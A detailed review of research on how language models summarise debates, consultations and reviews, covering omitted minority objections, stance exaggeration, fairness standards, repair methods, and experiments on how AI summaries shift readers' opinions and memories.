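The judge may be unreliable on this question. When it ranked five models by how well they represented people's views, its ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. A random ranking would agree with the human one at least that well about one time in six.

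The order of comments seems not to matter in collections of public opinion, although speaking order is very important in the Parliament. DeliberationBank's researchers tested GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model on up to 1,000 comments at a time and saw no consistent effect of order. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) incorrectly cites them as having found that models are sensitive to it. A plausible explanation for the test result is that responses to a consultation repeat one another, so a point that a model overlooks in one place appears again later. When only one member of parliament raises an objection, a model that overlooks it won't find it elsewhere in the debate.

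Older systems already handled rare arguments poorly. In *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024), van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT and two systems built to summarize arguments. One task was to match individual arguments to a list of key points. In all three collections tested, ChatGPT did worse on points that few people had made. The other systems mostly did too, although one did only slightly worse on one collection.

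The standard collection for this task had filtered out points with few supporters, so a system could ignore rare arguments there and lose nothing. The filtering removed more than repetition, because people with rare arguments were often talking about different things. In a consultation on Covid policy that kept the rare points, 64% of the noun phrases in the arguments behind them did not appear in the arguments behind the common points. In the filtered collection, the figure was 17%.

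In the same consultation, ChatGPT's list of key points matched the human list better when it had not read the comments. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to style, because ChatGPT imitated the comments it read, while the human list used neutral language. The result also means that a model can write a plausible account of public opinion from general knowledge, so a good score does not prove that it used the comments.

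### How often positions are reversed

None of these studies counted inversions. The closest evidence on summaries concerns tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and three small open models, all now several generations old, summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 reviews of electronic products. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

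| Change between source and summary | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of label | 21.9% to 26.2% | 14.5% to 34.5% |
| From positive to negative or the reverse | 0.1% to 0.8% | 1.6% to 4.0% |

Overall, the label changed in about a fifth of summaries, but nearly always to or from neutral. The most common change was from negative to neutral in summaries of interviews, and from positive to neutral in summaries of reviews. If these models lost objections, they more often softened them than turned them into praise.

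Even when the sentiment label changes, the summary may not contain a serious error. One reviewer liked a tablet's apps and wallpaper, complained about its storage and battery, and was sending it back. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary left out that the reviewer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time, but it kept the main complaints, some of the praise and the decision to return the tablet.

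Tone also doesn't reliably show who holds which position. The summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions on doughnuts had one supporter and one critic, like the original debate, so its tone would be much the same. The low rate of outright flips is therefore reassuring about reviews, which have one author, but much less so about debates.

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether newer models preserve a position, though it did not test summaries. The researchers gave each model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and asked it to write an argument for that position. The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read the argument and tried to identify the position. Across 112 propositions, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of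 the time with the standard instructions.

Exaggeration was a large part of the problem. GPT-5.4's results show how uneven the losses were:

| Original position | Share recovered by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Strong agreement | 99.6% |
| Agreement | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagreement | 13.6% |
| Strong disagreement | 98.2% |

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong positions but rarely preserved mild ones. It turned many mild positions into strong ones and reversed some. When it had to argue mildly that people should abandon AI, it sometimes read its own argument as opposing the idea. Asking it to check its work and letting it reason for longer raised the overall rate of preserved positions from 59% to 77.5%, but exaggeration remained the most common error.

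A summariser starts from a text that someone else wrote, which should make the position easier to preserve than in this test. In half of the test, though, a model reads an argument and states the author's position, which is closer to summarising. Liu and colleagues found signs on one proposition that errors arise in that half too. If summaries exaggerate in the same way, a minister could be told that residents strongly oppose a plan when they only have reservations, which would misrepresent their position without reversing it.

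A model summarising a debate also has to attribute each argument to the right side. Deas and McKeown tested this in 2024 with a collection called PoliSum. They gave models about ten passages from American opinion articles, roughly half from the left and half from the right, and asked for a one-sentence summary of each side's view. The weakest models drew about equally on both sides' passages, whichever side they were asked to summarise. The larger ones, including GPT-4o, drew mainly on the correct side's passages.

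Political science students rated a sample of the summaries. GPT-4o's summaries scored 3.2 for conveying a side's stance and 2.9 for conveying that side's reasoning, while summaries by human editors scored 2.9 and 1.8. GPT-4o's sentences were twice as long as the editors', which left more room for reasons.

The task may also be easier than it looks, because a model can use what it learned in training about what the American left and right tend to believe. In a local dispute about a car ban, it would have to work out who is on which side from the text alone.

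### Representing people and representing arguments

Researchers disagree about what makes a summary of many opinions fair. Suppose 100 people respond to a consultation on the car ban. Ninety support it because they want cleaner air. Seven shopkeepers object that trade will fall, two people object that ambulances will be slower, and one objects that the city will lose parking income.

One standard is that a summary should represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. *REFER* (2025) applies it to models by comparing the mix of opinions in a summary with the mix in the source. Under this standard, a 200-word summary of the consultation would give about four words to the argument about ambulances. The standard is right for a reader who wants to know how much support the ban has or which concerns are widespread, but poor for one who has to decide whether the ban is safe, because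 a good argument about ambulances is just as good if only two people thought of it.

Another standard is to represent every distinct position, however few people hold it. In *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2023) defend this standard from the standpoint of people who read summaries, rather than those whose views are summarised. They tested it on groups of about 20 tweets on Covid policy. If 20 tweets were for face masks and one was against, a summary would need to include both positions by their measure. But the measure covers only support, opposition and neutrality, so it doesn't show whether a summary preserves the different reasons for opposing masks.

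Judges, legislators and researchers mostly need this second standard, applied to reasons as well as positions. A court, for example, has to answer an objection whether one party raised it or five did. But the standard can badly mislead readers about how much support each position has. Three of the four reasons in the car-ban consultation are against the ban, so a summary that gave each reason one sentence would make the responses look mostly negative, even though 90% of respondents support the plan.

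A third possibility is to give both sides equal space. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) asked raters to prefer the summary that "equally covers negative and positive opinions". This works when opinion is evenly split, but for the car ban it would make a large majority look like a tie. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) instructed evaluators to check both whether a summary implies consensus when opinions are split and whether it exaggerates minority views.

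Official readers of a consultation usually need to know both how many people took each side and what their reasons were. A summary can give both if it states the numbers instead of hinting at them through the space it gives each view:

> Ninety of 100 respondents supported the ban, citing cleaner air. Seven objected that trade would fall, two that ambulances would be slower and one that parking income would drop.

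This works only if the numbers are right. Counting arguments requires matching them to points, which the early ChatGPT did badly. People also choose whether to respond. If a cycling club had urged its members to write in, the 90% would be a bad estimate of what the city thinks, even if the responses were counted accurately.

Adding numbers is harder when there are hundreds of different reasons and room for only ten. Justified representation, a rule from voting theory, offers a compromise for choosing a short list of opinions to represent a large group. If the list has ten places and there are 1,000 participants, then any 100 people who agree on an opinion must include at least one person who approves of something on the list. The rule keeps a majority from taking every place, but it guarantees nothing to groups below a certain size, such as 99 people with the same objection in this example.

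A stricter version requires each chosen opinion to represent about the same number of participants. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that a list can satisfy even this version and still contain redundant opinions. If 900 of the 1,000 participants want the ban because it would make the air cleaner, nine of the ten chosen opinions could be different wordings of that one reason.

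## Tests of ways to keep both sides in a summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that better models don't represent unusual opinions any more fairly, so researchers have tried changing the way models summarise. The simplest change is to add a sentence to the instructions. Other methods split the work into stages, or decide what the summary will report before a model writes any prose.

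### Asking for balance

Cunningham and colleagues added one sentence to their instructions for summarising parliamentary debates: "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary." The addition had no significant effect on how much any of the five models favoured early or late speakers, and it may have made some summaries worse. Judging by the published curves, GPT-5's score fell from 0.50 to 0.32 for the first speaker and from 0.42 to 0.28 for one in the middle. Perhaps GPT-5 gave everyone one short line, which would leave little of each speech to match, but this can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

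Elaraby and Litman tried asking four small models for key arguments. This helped only the two Qwen models, slightly and only on legal cases. In some tests it reduced coverage.

Larger models can also fail to follow such requests. In *MoDS*, Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 about ten documents on a debatable question and told it to use as many of them as possible. Its summaries cited only 52% of the documents in one collection and 59% in another.

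### Summarising each speech first

Staged summarisation worked better, at least in its longer form. Cunningham and colleagues had a model fill in a form for each speech, with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments for it, any proposals, and two or three quotations. In the short version, the model wrote the debate summary directly from these forms. In the long version, it first summarised the positions, issues, arguments and proposals separately across all the speeches, then combined the four summaries. Summarising a debate of 25 speeches this way takes 30 requests to the model instead of one.

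The table shows the scores that the published curves imply for the first, middle and last speakers.

| Model | One step | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
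| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that staging reduces speaking-order bias in all the models, but their figures support this only for the long version. The short version barely changed the Claude models' summaries, and it made the two small models favour the last speakers much more than before. Only GPT-5 clearly did well with it.

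The long version was more even partly because it covered the first speakers less well. Haiku's average score over a whole debate hardly moved, from 0.21 to 0.22, so staging mostly shifted its coverage among speakers. Sonnet's coverage improved overall, with its average rising from 0.23 to 0.28.

The Claude models still covered left-of-centre speakers more fully and scored lower on speeches in languages other than English. Staging did not clearly help with those languages, except in Haiku's summaries of speeches in languages with a moderate amount of text online.

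Cunningham and colleagues review earlier research, which found that staging improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened summaries of every other kind of text. They think their method succeeds because the form breaks a debate into meaningful parts. This is plausible, but they didn't test staging without the form, so they can't separate the form's effect from that of the extra steps.

The scoring may also favour the staged summaries, because it reconstructs each speech under the same headings as the form. The comparison doesn't adjust for summary length, so a longer summary could score higher just because it has room for more content.

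The form has no line for what a speaker is replying to. If one member says that a ban would ruin shops and another answers with the result of a trial, the forms record both arguments but not that the second rebuts the first. The long version then separates the arguments from the positions they support, so the model writes the final summary without a record of how they fit together.

### A speaker for every document

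Balepur and colleagues modelled their system, MoDS, on a panel discussion. It answers yes-or-no questions on which the documents disagree, such as "Is law school worth it?", in five steps:

1. A model plans a few topics, such as tuition costs and the job market.
2. A "moderator" model picks the documents relevant to each topic and writes a separate question for each of them.
3. A "speaker" model for each chosen document finds the three most relevant passages, then lists facts from them that favour yes and facts that favour no.
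4. The system files these facts in an outline under their topic, document and side.
5. A model writes the summary from the outline.

The tests covered 473 questions in two collections and used GPT-4 for every step of the method and for every rival method. The table gives results for the collection built from a debating website, with three topics per summary. Imbalance measures how unevenly a summary cites "yes" and "no" documents, and 0 means an even split. Seventy-six people rated a sample of the summaries on a scale of 1 to 5.

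| Method | Documents cited | Documents cited per paragraph | Imbalance | Balance rating | Readability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents at once | 59% | 28% | 0.21 | 3.55 | 4.44 |
| Staged summarisation | 79% | 36% | 0.09 | 3.70 | 4.46 |
| MoDS | 87% | 61% | 0.07 | 4.03 | 4.43 |

Every method had to write three sentences per topic, so MoDS didn't achieve this by writing longer summaries. Readers found its summaries about as readable as the others, although its paragraphs repeated one another slightly more. On the other collection, readers rated MoDS and staged summarisation similarly for balance (4.04 and 3.94) and found the staged summaries easier to read.

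Most of the benefit came from consulting the documents separately. When one request covered all of them, the share of documents that reached the outline fell from about 78% to 46%. The moderator lowered this share because it left some documents out of each topic, but each document it chose contributed more facts.

MoDS was designed to do what the citation measures score, so the readers' ratings are more convincing. The measures also count every citation of a "no" document as support for the "no" side, even if the summary cites it for a point it concedes to the "yes" side. In one outline about electric cars, the same document supplies facts for both sides. A summary could therefore cite equal numbers of "yes" and "no" documents and still give mostly one side's reasons.

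The outline can put facts on the wrong side. In a check of its yes and no labels, 80% were correct, so about one fact in five may support the opposite answer or neither. For example, the electric-car outline lists General Motors' choice of lead-acid batteries for their durability as a reason electric cars are beneficial. The outline also shows only whether a fact favours yes or no, not which other fact it responds to, so an objection and the reply to it would appear on opposite sides with nothing to connect them.

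### Choosing the best of several drafts

A system can generate several summaries and keep the best one, instead of controlling how the model writes. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write nine summaries of the left's or the right's view of a political topic. A larger Qwen model scored each summary for coverage and for faithfulness, meaning whether the summary stuck to what that side's articles supported, and the system kept the one with the highest score.

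They also used these scores to train the Llama model on pairs of its own summaries, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred example, so the training required no human ratings. Annotators then counted the key points in the summaries from each method.

| Method | Key points included | Key points omitted | Points not in the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| One draft, revised after self-criticism | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
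| Debate between three copies of the model | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Best of nine drafts | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on its own scored drafts | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Reranking, which Ri and colleagues call a strong method, beat both self-criticism and debate. But choosing from nine drafts added only one key point for every five summaries, and the chosen draft still left out almost three key points. Training helped more, but the trained model still omitted more key points than it included.

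A weak scorer may have limited the gains. Ri and colleagues wrote 370 test summaries with known coverage and faithfulness, then checked how often different measures picked the better of two summaries of the same articles. A small LLM judge was right 74% of the time on coverage and 54% on faithfulness, against 50% for guessing. BERTScore's recall was right 82% of the time on coverage, and AlignScore, a model built to check facts, was right 77% of the time on faithfulness. The Qwen judge that chose between the nine drafts was larger, so it may have done better. However, the test suggests that a judge whose scores broadly track quality can still be poor at choosing between two drafts, which reranking requires.

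Reranking also can't recover an objection that every draft leaves out. This is a serious limit, given how consistently models omit the same material.

Each summary in this study covers only one side, so the method improves the account of each side's case but doesn't determine how much space each side should get. It also doesn't show which of the right's reasons answers which of the left's. The same procedure could select drafts that keep objections and replies together, but it would need a scorer that can detect whether a draft does this.

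### Deciding the verdict before writing

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* uses a formula, rather than the model writing the summary, to decide how to balance conflicting opinions. It summarises film reviews, with an average of 94 critics per film. A model first records whether each critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, including the plot, script and performances. The formula then combines the critics' opinions into one verdict on each aspect. Finally, a model turns the verdicts into sentences and the sentences into a paragraph.

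The formula chooses the verdicts that disagree least with the critics overall. If each critic's opinion *c* of the plot is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the total disagreement with each possible verdict is:

> "good" = (1 − *c*₁) + (1 − *c*₂) + … + (1 − *c*ₙ)
>
> "bad" = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

Suppose 52 critics liked the plot and 42 didn't. Calling it "good" contradicts 42 critics and calling it "bad" contradicts 52, so the verdict is "good", the same as if all 94 had liked it. The paper presents this method as an alternative to majority voting, but with scores of 0 and 1 it gives the same answer as a majority vote on each aspect, except that a tie counts as half good and half bad.

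The disagreement between critics is therefore lost before the summary is written. Only contrasts between aspects remain, such as strong performances in a film with a weak plot. For the drama *The Words*, no summary written from the verdicts alone mentions any disagreement among critics. GPT-5's summary written directly from the reviews reports that critics faulted the film's execution but gave the performances some praise.

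An LLM judge nevertheless gave the method good marks for preserving disagreement. The table shows the judge's scores out of 10 for contrast, which was supposed to measure whether a summary reports that some reviewers praised an aspect and others criticised it. "Directly from the reviews" means the model was instructed to combine all the reviews in one step.

| Model | Directly from the reviews | From the combined verdicts |
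|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |

The judge probably gave credit for contrasts between aspects, because the verdicts contained little else to contrast. The large gains also came from models that did very badly without help. For *The Words*, both Llama models responded to the direct request with programming instructions instead of a summary. GPT-5, the strongest model, did worse with help. The researchers themselves inspected summaries of 50 films and found the same pattern as the judge, but they had chosen those films because the judge's scores for different methods diverged.

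The method also drops the critics' reasons, so the final stages receive a verdict that the script was bad but not why any critic thought so. In the example in the instructions, a negative verdict becomes "The script lacks depth and coherence," though critics who disliked the script might have complained about clichés instead. The method could avoid some of these problems by passing on the number of critics on each side and their most common reasons.

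### Claims, reasons and numbers of supporters

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARQUSUMM*, keep both reasons and numbers. Their system summarises online discussions as a list of claims, with the reasons for each claim underneath and the number of times people gave each reason. One entry might read:

> Remote work improves productivity
>
> – Less time wasted on commuting (22)
>
> – Fewer distractions at home (14)

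A model first extracts the claims and reasons from each comment, following instructions that mention Toulmin's theory. The system then groups claims that support one another. It uses a model to rate how strongly each claim in a pair supports the other, and also checks whether the reasons for one claim support the other claim. It doesn't rely on similar wording, because two similar sentences can express opposite views. It then groups the reasons under each claim in a similar way, and a model writes a short label for every group.

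Crowdworkers compared summaries that give claims with reasons against ordinary prose and a plain list of key points. The helpfulness scores were 54.5 for claims with reasons, 36.7 for prose and 8.8 for key points. Tang and colleagues emphasise that their format did up to seven times better than key points. Its lead over prose was smaller, and under the model behind these scores, readers would prefer it to prose about 60% of the time. The prose came from a system published in 2021, so a current model might write more helpful prose.

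The counts are rough. In Reddit discussions, 81% of the reasons that the system matched to a group belonged there, but it found only 43% of the matches it should have made. At those rates, about 18 of the 22 mentions in the commuting example would be correct, and the true total would be around 41. Readers could still tell which reasons were most common if the system misses about the same share of each. GPT-4o-mini judged which matches were correct, so the 81% and 43% are also approximate.

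Tang and colleagues also checked whether the reasons supported the claims above them. For the best version of the system, which uses GPT-4.1, another language model judged that between 76% and 83% of the reasons did, depending on the website. The rest were either irrelevant or counted against the claim, so a reader could mistake an objection for support.

The format cannot show that one argument attacks another. If some people reply that remote work makes it harder to train new staff, their argument becomes a separate claim elsewhere in the list, and nothing marks it as a reply to the first. In the car-ban text, the trial result would appear as a reason for the ban, or for some new claim about trade, but not as a reply to the shopkeepers. An obvious extension would be to add a line for objections under each claim and a line for replies under each objection. The system would then have to identify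 attacks reliably, which is still difficult for models in parliamentary debates.

### False balance

Including both sides can also distort a text. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible or significant despite a clear consensus or strong evidence for one side. It gives the example of a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but said it was fine for others to keep questioning his birthplace. False balance often starts with journalists' good intention of letting readers make up their own minds.

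Balepur and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting MoDS to questions with two equally valid answers, which rules out questions like "Is the earth flat?" Their documents were also fairly evenly divided, with an average of 62% on the larger side in one collection and 65% in the other. So their results don't show how MoDS would handle a lopsided debate.

Balepur and colleagues' imbalance measure would give a poor score to a summary that accurately reflected a lopsided debate. Suppose that 90 of 100 documents support a car ban and 10 oppose it. A summary that cited them in that proportion would score about 0.37 by the usual formula, much worse than GPT-4's average of 0.21 when it read all the documents at once. A summary that cited five documents from each side would get a perfect 0. They also report how closely the citations match the division in the source, and the 90-to-10 summary would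 get a perfect score on that measure. They consider the even split more important for their task, which is reasonable for evenly divided questions but would be a mistake for this one.

Some systems are designed to treat both sides equally. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes an automated news writer that summarises the arguments for and against a topic separately, then merges the summaries with instructions to represent both sides equally. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a method that selects a balanced subset of opinions before passing any to the model. This saves money, but a model given only the selection can't report the original proportions unless the system supplies them.

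*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) uses a more careful instruction. It tells a model that its documents may lean to one side, and not to accept a conclusion just because a document is longer or more forcefully worded. The model should weigh the strongest evidence on both sides, and report disagreement if the question is "genuinely contested". This avoids treating every question as a tie, but the model now has to decide which questions are contested. When summarizing a debate, it could drop an objection because it treats the matter as settled, even though the speakers did not.

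A summary should report the balance in its source, which may differ from the balance of evidence in the world. If a member of parliament says something false, the summary can report it as that member's claim, along with any correction another speaker made.

A rule that requires a summary to include the shopkeepers' objection should also require the trial result. None of these studies measured how often a repaired summary keeps an objection but omits the reply to it.

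## Experiments on people who read AI summaries

A summary that omits the author's reply to an objection misleads readers only if they draw the wrong conclusion from what remains. An experiment could easily test this directly by giving one group the car-ban text and each of three other groups a summary that omits the objection, omits the reply, or includes both. Everyone would then say who opposes the ban, why, and how the author answers. There seems to be no such experiment on AI summaries, and none that compares how well readers of a source and readers of its summary recall counterarguments.

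Most experiments vary the slant or accuracy of a summary, then measure people's attitudes, memory or trust. Their results are still relevant to what happens when summaries lose parts of an argument, because a summary that reports only benefits has left out every objection, and one that reports praise as complaint has reversed the source's meaning.

### One-sided summaries

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About four-fifths of participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o at the top or middle of the page. The researchers had told the model to emphasise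 only the benefits or only the harms.

The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people on six-point scales, compared with those who saw no summary. Positive numbers are shifts in favour of the product or practice, and the figures in brackets are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (0.27) |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (0.09) | −0.35 (0.21) |
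| Views on policy | +0.06 (0.04) | −0.34 (0.23) |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation is modest. It means that about 60% of people who saw a benefit summary would have a more favourable attitude than the average person who saw none. Only the harm summaries clearly influenced intentions and policy views as well, although Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries in general do. The effects of the benefit summaries on those two outcomes were small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of summary was also small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that warnings persuade better than praise.

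The summary's position on the page mattered less. Harm summaries lowered attitudes by a further 0.26 points when they appeared at the top instead of the middle, but position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the same headlines and snippets that everyone saw, so the summaries added no information. People who read a benefit summary had the four results about harms on the same page, and their views still shifted towards the benefits. Someone who saw only the summary would not see those four results, so the effect could well be larger when the summary replaces the source.

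Readers of a benefit summary saw many of the benefits twice and the harms only once, so repetition might explain some of the shift in their attitudes. A group with a balanced summary would have helped to rule this out. People also answered the questions straight after seeing the page, so the experiment doesn't show whether their new attitudes lasted.

Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, and both kinds of summary had more effect on some outcomes among people who trusted AI. However, Xu and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with the topic only after they had seen the page, so a persuasive summary might have changed how familiar they felt.

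Few real summaries are as slanted as the ones Xu and colleagues used. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined news summaries from three browsers with built-in AI. The summaries toned down the anger in 56.1% of angry articles and introduced anger into only 2.3% of the others. The effects Xu and colleagues found are therefore probably larger than those of ordinary summaries.

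Even accurate summaries can shift readers' opinions slightly. In a *PNAS Nexus* study, chatbots' summaries of historical events, written in answer to neutral questions, had this effect (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). The researchers attribute the shifts to subtle differences in framing, caused by biases the models acquired in training, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*. Checking the summaries for false sentences would not catch these differences.

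A small experiment on shopping found a much larger effect. Alessa and colleagues, who had measured how often summaries change a text's tone, gave 70 people either product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people who read the reviews would buy the product in 52% of cases, compared with about 84% for those who read the summaries. That gap of 32 percentage points means the summary readers were about 60% more likely to buy, not 32% more likely, as UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* states.

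The university attributes the gap to the summaries' positive framing. But the team selected reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions, so the result doesn't show the effect of a typical summary. In their larger test, the most common change in summaries of reviews was from positive to neutral, which is unlikely to increase sales.

### Summaries that contradict the source

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an inversion. The researchers took Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags, and swapped the judgments by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each. For the camera, customers praise the picture quality in one version and raise concerns about it in the other.

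The 278 participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They rated it three times, first after reading the seller's description, then after reading either the summary or four customer reviews, and finally after reading the other. Each person saw all four combinations of positive and negative summaries and reviews, so for half the products the summary contradicted the reviews.

On average, attitudes moved 0.64 points towards the summary on a five-point scale, but the shifts varied widely. The table gives the shifts that the published coefficients imply for someone whose earlier rating was average.

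| When people read the summary | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| After the reviews | 0.62 | 0.16 |

A negative summary read first shifted people's ratings almost five times as much as a positive one. Wang and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that bad reviews influence shoppers more than good ones. The rating scale may also partly explain the difference, because people who have just read a seller's description probably like the product already, so their ratings have more room to fall than to rise.

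Wang and colleagues also conclude that people anchor on the first source they read, staying close to their first impression. This fits the reviews better than the summaries. A summary had much less influence on people who had already read the reviews, but the reviews had the same influence whether people read them before or after a summary. When the two conflicted, the reviews moved ratings about twice as far. A misleading summary therefore strongly influenced people's opinions until they read the reviews, and then their opinions moved back towards what the reviews said.

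That is encouraging, but the source in this experiment was four short reviews, all positive or all negative, and the survey showed them to every participant. Someone reading a summary of a long court judgment would have to search the judgment for the passage that corrects the summary. The summary might also have reversed the meaning of only one paragraph and reported many others correctly.

People did not seem to notice how much the summaries had influenced them. They ranked the reviews as by far the most helpful source, and rated the summaries about as helpful as the seller's description. In about 28% of cases, the summary had moved a person's rating more than the reviews had, yet the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite mismatch occurred in about 5% of cases.

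Wang and colleagues interpret this as reliance that people don't recognise, but some of it may be sensible. If a summary says that a camera is bad and four customers then explain how theirs broke, the reviews may not change the reader's rating, but they give good grounds for it. The reader could reasonably call the reviews more helpful even though the summary caused the shift in rating.

### How much disagreement readers see

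Product ratings don't show whether readers understand who disagrees with whom. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) studied this more directly in an experiment in which 144 people read simulated online discussions of political topics. The experiment compared the comments alone with two kinds of AI summary, one that described the discussion in prose and one that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

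The prose summaries made polarised discussions look balanced, and people who read them changed their opinions less. According to a review of *Narratives and Perspectives* on the CHI 2026 map, a site about papers from a human-computer interaction conference, people saw the summary before the comments. So the false impression of balance persisted even after they read the discussion itself.

This is the clearest evidence so far that an AI summary can mislead people about the state of a dispute. A likely reason is that prose gives each side a sentence or two, which hides how many people are on each side and how fiercely they disagree. This can happen even if every sentence is accurate and the summary includes every objection.

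The effect on opinions was not necessarily harmful. Strong comments from one side can sway readers, and a calmer summary may protect them from that pressure. Readers could then understand the discussion less accurately but judge the issue more independently.

The percentages had the opposite effect, making people conform more to the majority than reading the comments alone did. Adding numbers is therefore an imperfect way to fix a summary. "Ninety of 100 respondents supported the ban" would prevent a false impression of balance, but it might also make the objection about ambulances seem weaker than it is.

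GPT-4.5 wrote the discussions, in which commenters argued strongly for or against a topic in either a civil or a toxic tone. All participants were in the United States and had a fixed time to read. Real discussions contain more half-hearted and off-topic comments, and their readers can stop at any time, so the size of the effect might differ outside the laboratory.

Summaries can also change what people write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media where people could join the discussions. AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic. But people engaged less with the discussions, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary.

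Govers and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect on people's willingness to take part. The studies may disagree because saying you would join a discussion is different from joining it. The similarity between comments and summaries matters more for arguments. If a summary of the car-ban debate omitted the objection about ambulances, later commenters might be less likely to raise it, and the next summary would have even less material on it. Neither study tested this.

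### Memory of the source

If people who attended a hearing later read a faulty AI summary of it, the summary could alter what they report. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* with a 25-second animation of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign (the American "give way") in the other.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of two video clips. Nineteen of the summaries did not mention that the car hit anyone, and on average the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. Two clips, two models and one prompt are too few to estimate a general error rate, and summarising video is a different task from summarising text.

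In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips. They read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later and then took a test with two choices per question. Some summaries were accurate. In the others, Sim and colleagues had replaced the sign with the one from the other clip.

| Summary | Correct answers about the sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Wrong sign | 44.8% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so people who read the wrong summary did slightly worse than chance. They remembered at least part of the clip, because 96.6% of answers to a question about whether it was day or night were correct. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that it made no difference whether people thought an AI or a human had written the summary, or how much they trusted AI. Trust had made some difference to persuasion in the work by Xu and colleagues.

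The gap of 39 percentage points overstates the damage. Accurate summaries probably helped people who had forgotten the sign, so part of the gap is the benefit of a good summary. Adding a group that read no summary would separate the two effects. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the memory changed. Someone unsure about the sign might have trusted the text they had just read.

Psychologists found similar effects long before chatbots. SmarterArticles describes a 1978 study by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, in which misleading information given after a series of slides made people less accurate about a road sign they had seen. Reading a wrong account of an event can therefore distort people's memory of it, whoever wrote the account. AI makes such accounts easier to produce, and people may read them more often.

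Sim and colleagues tested one kind of misrepresentation, a substituted detail. They didn't test whether a summary that omits the collision makes witnesses less likely to report it, although omission was the models' most striking fault. So the experiment doesn't show whether a councillor who heard the shopkeepers object and then read minutes without the objection would forget it or notice that it was missing.

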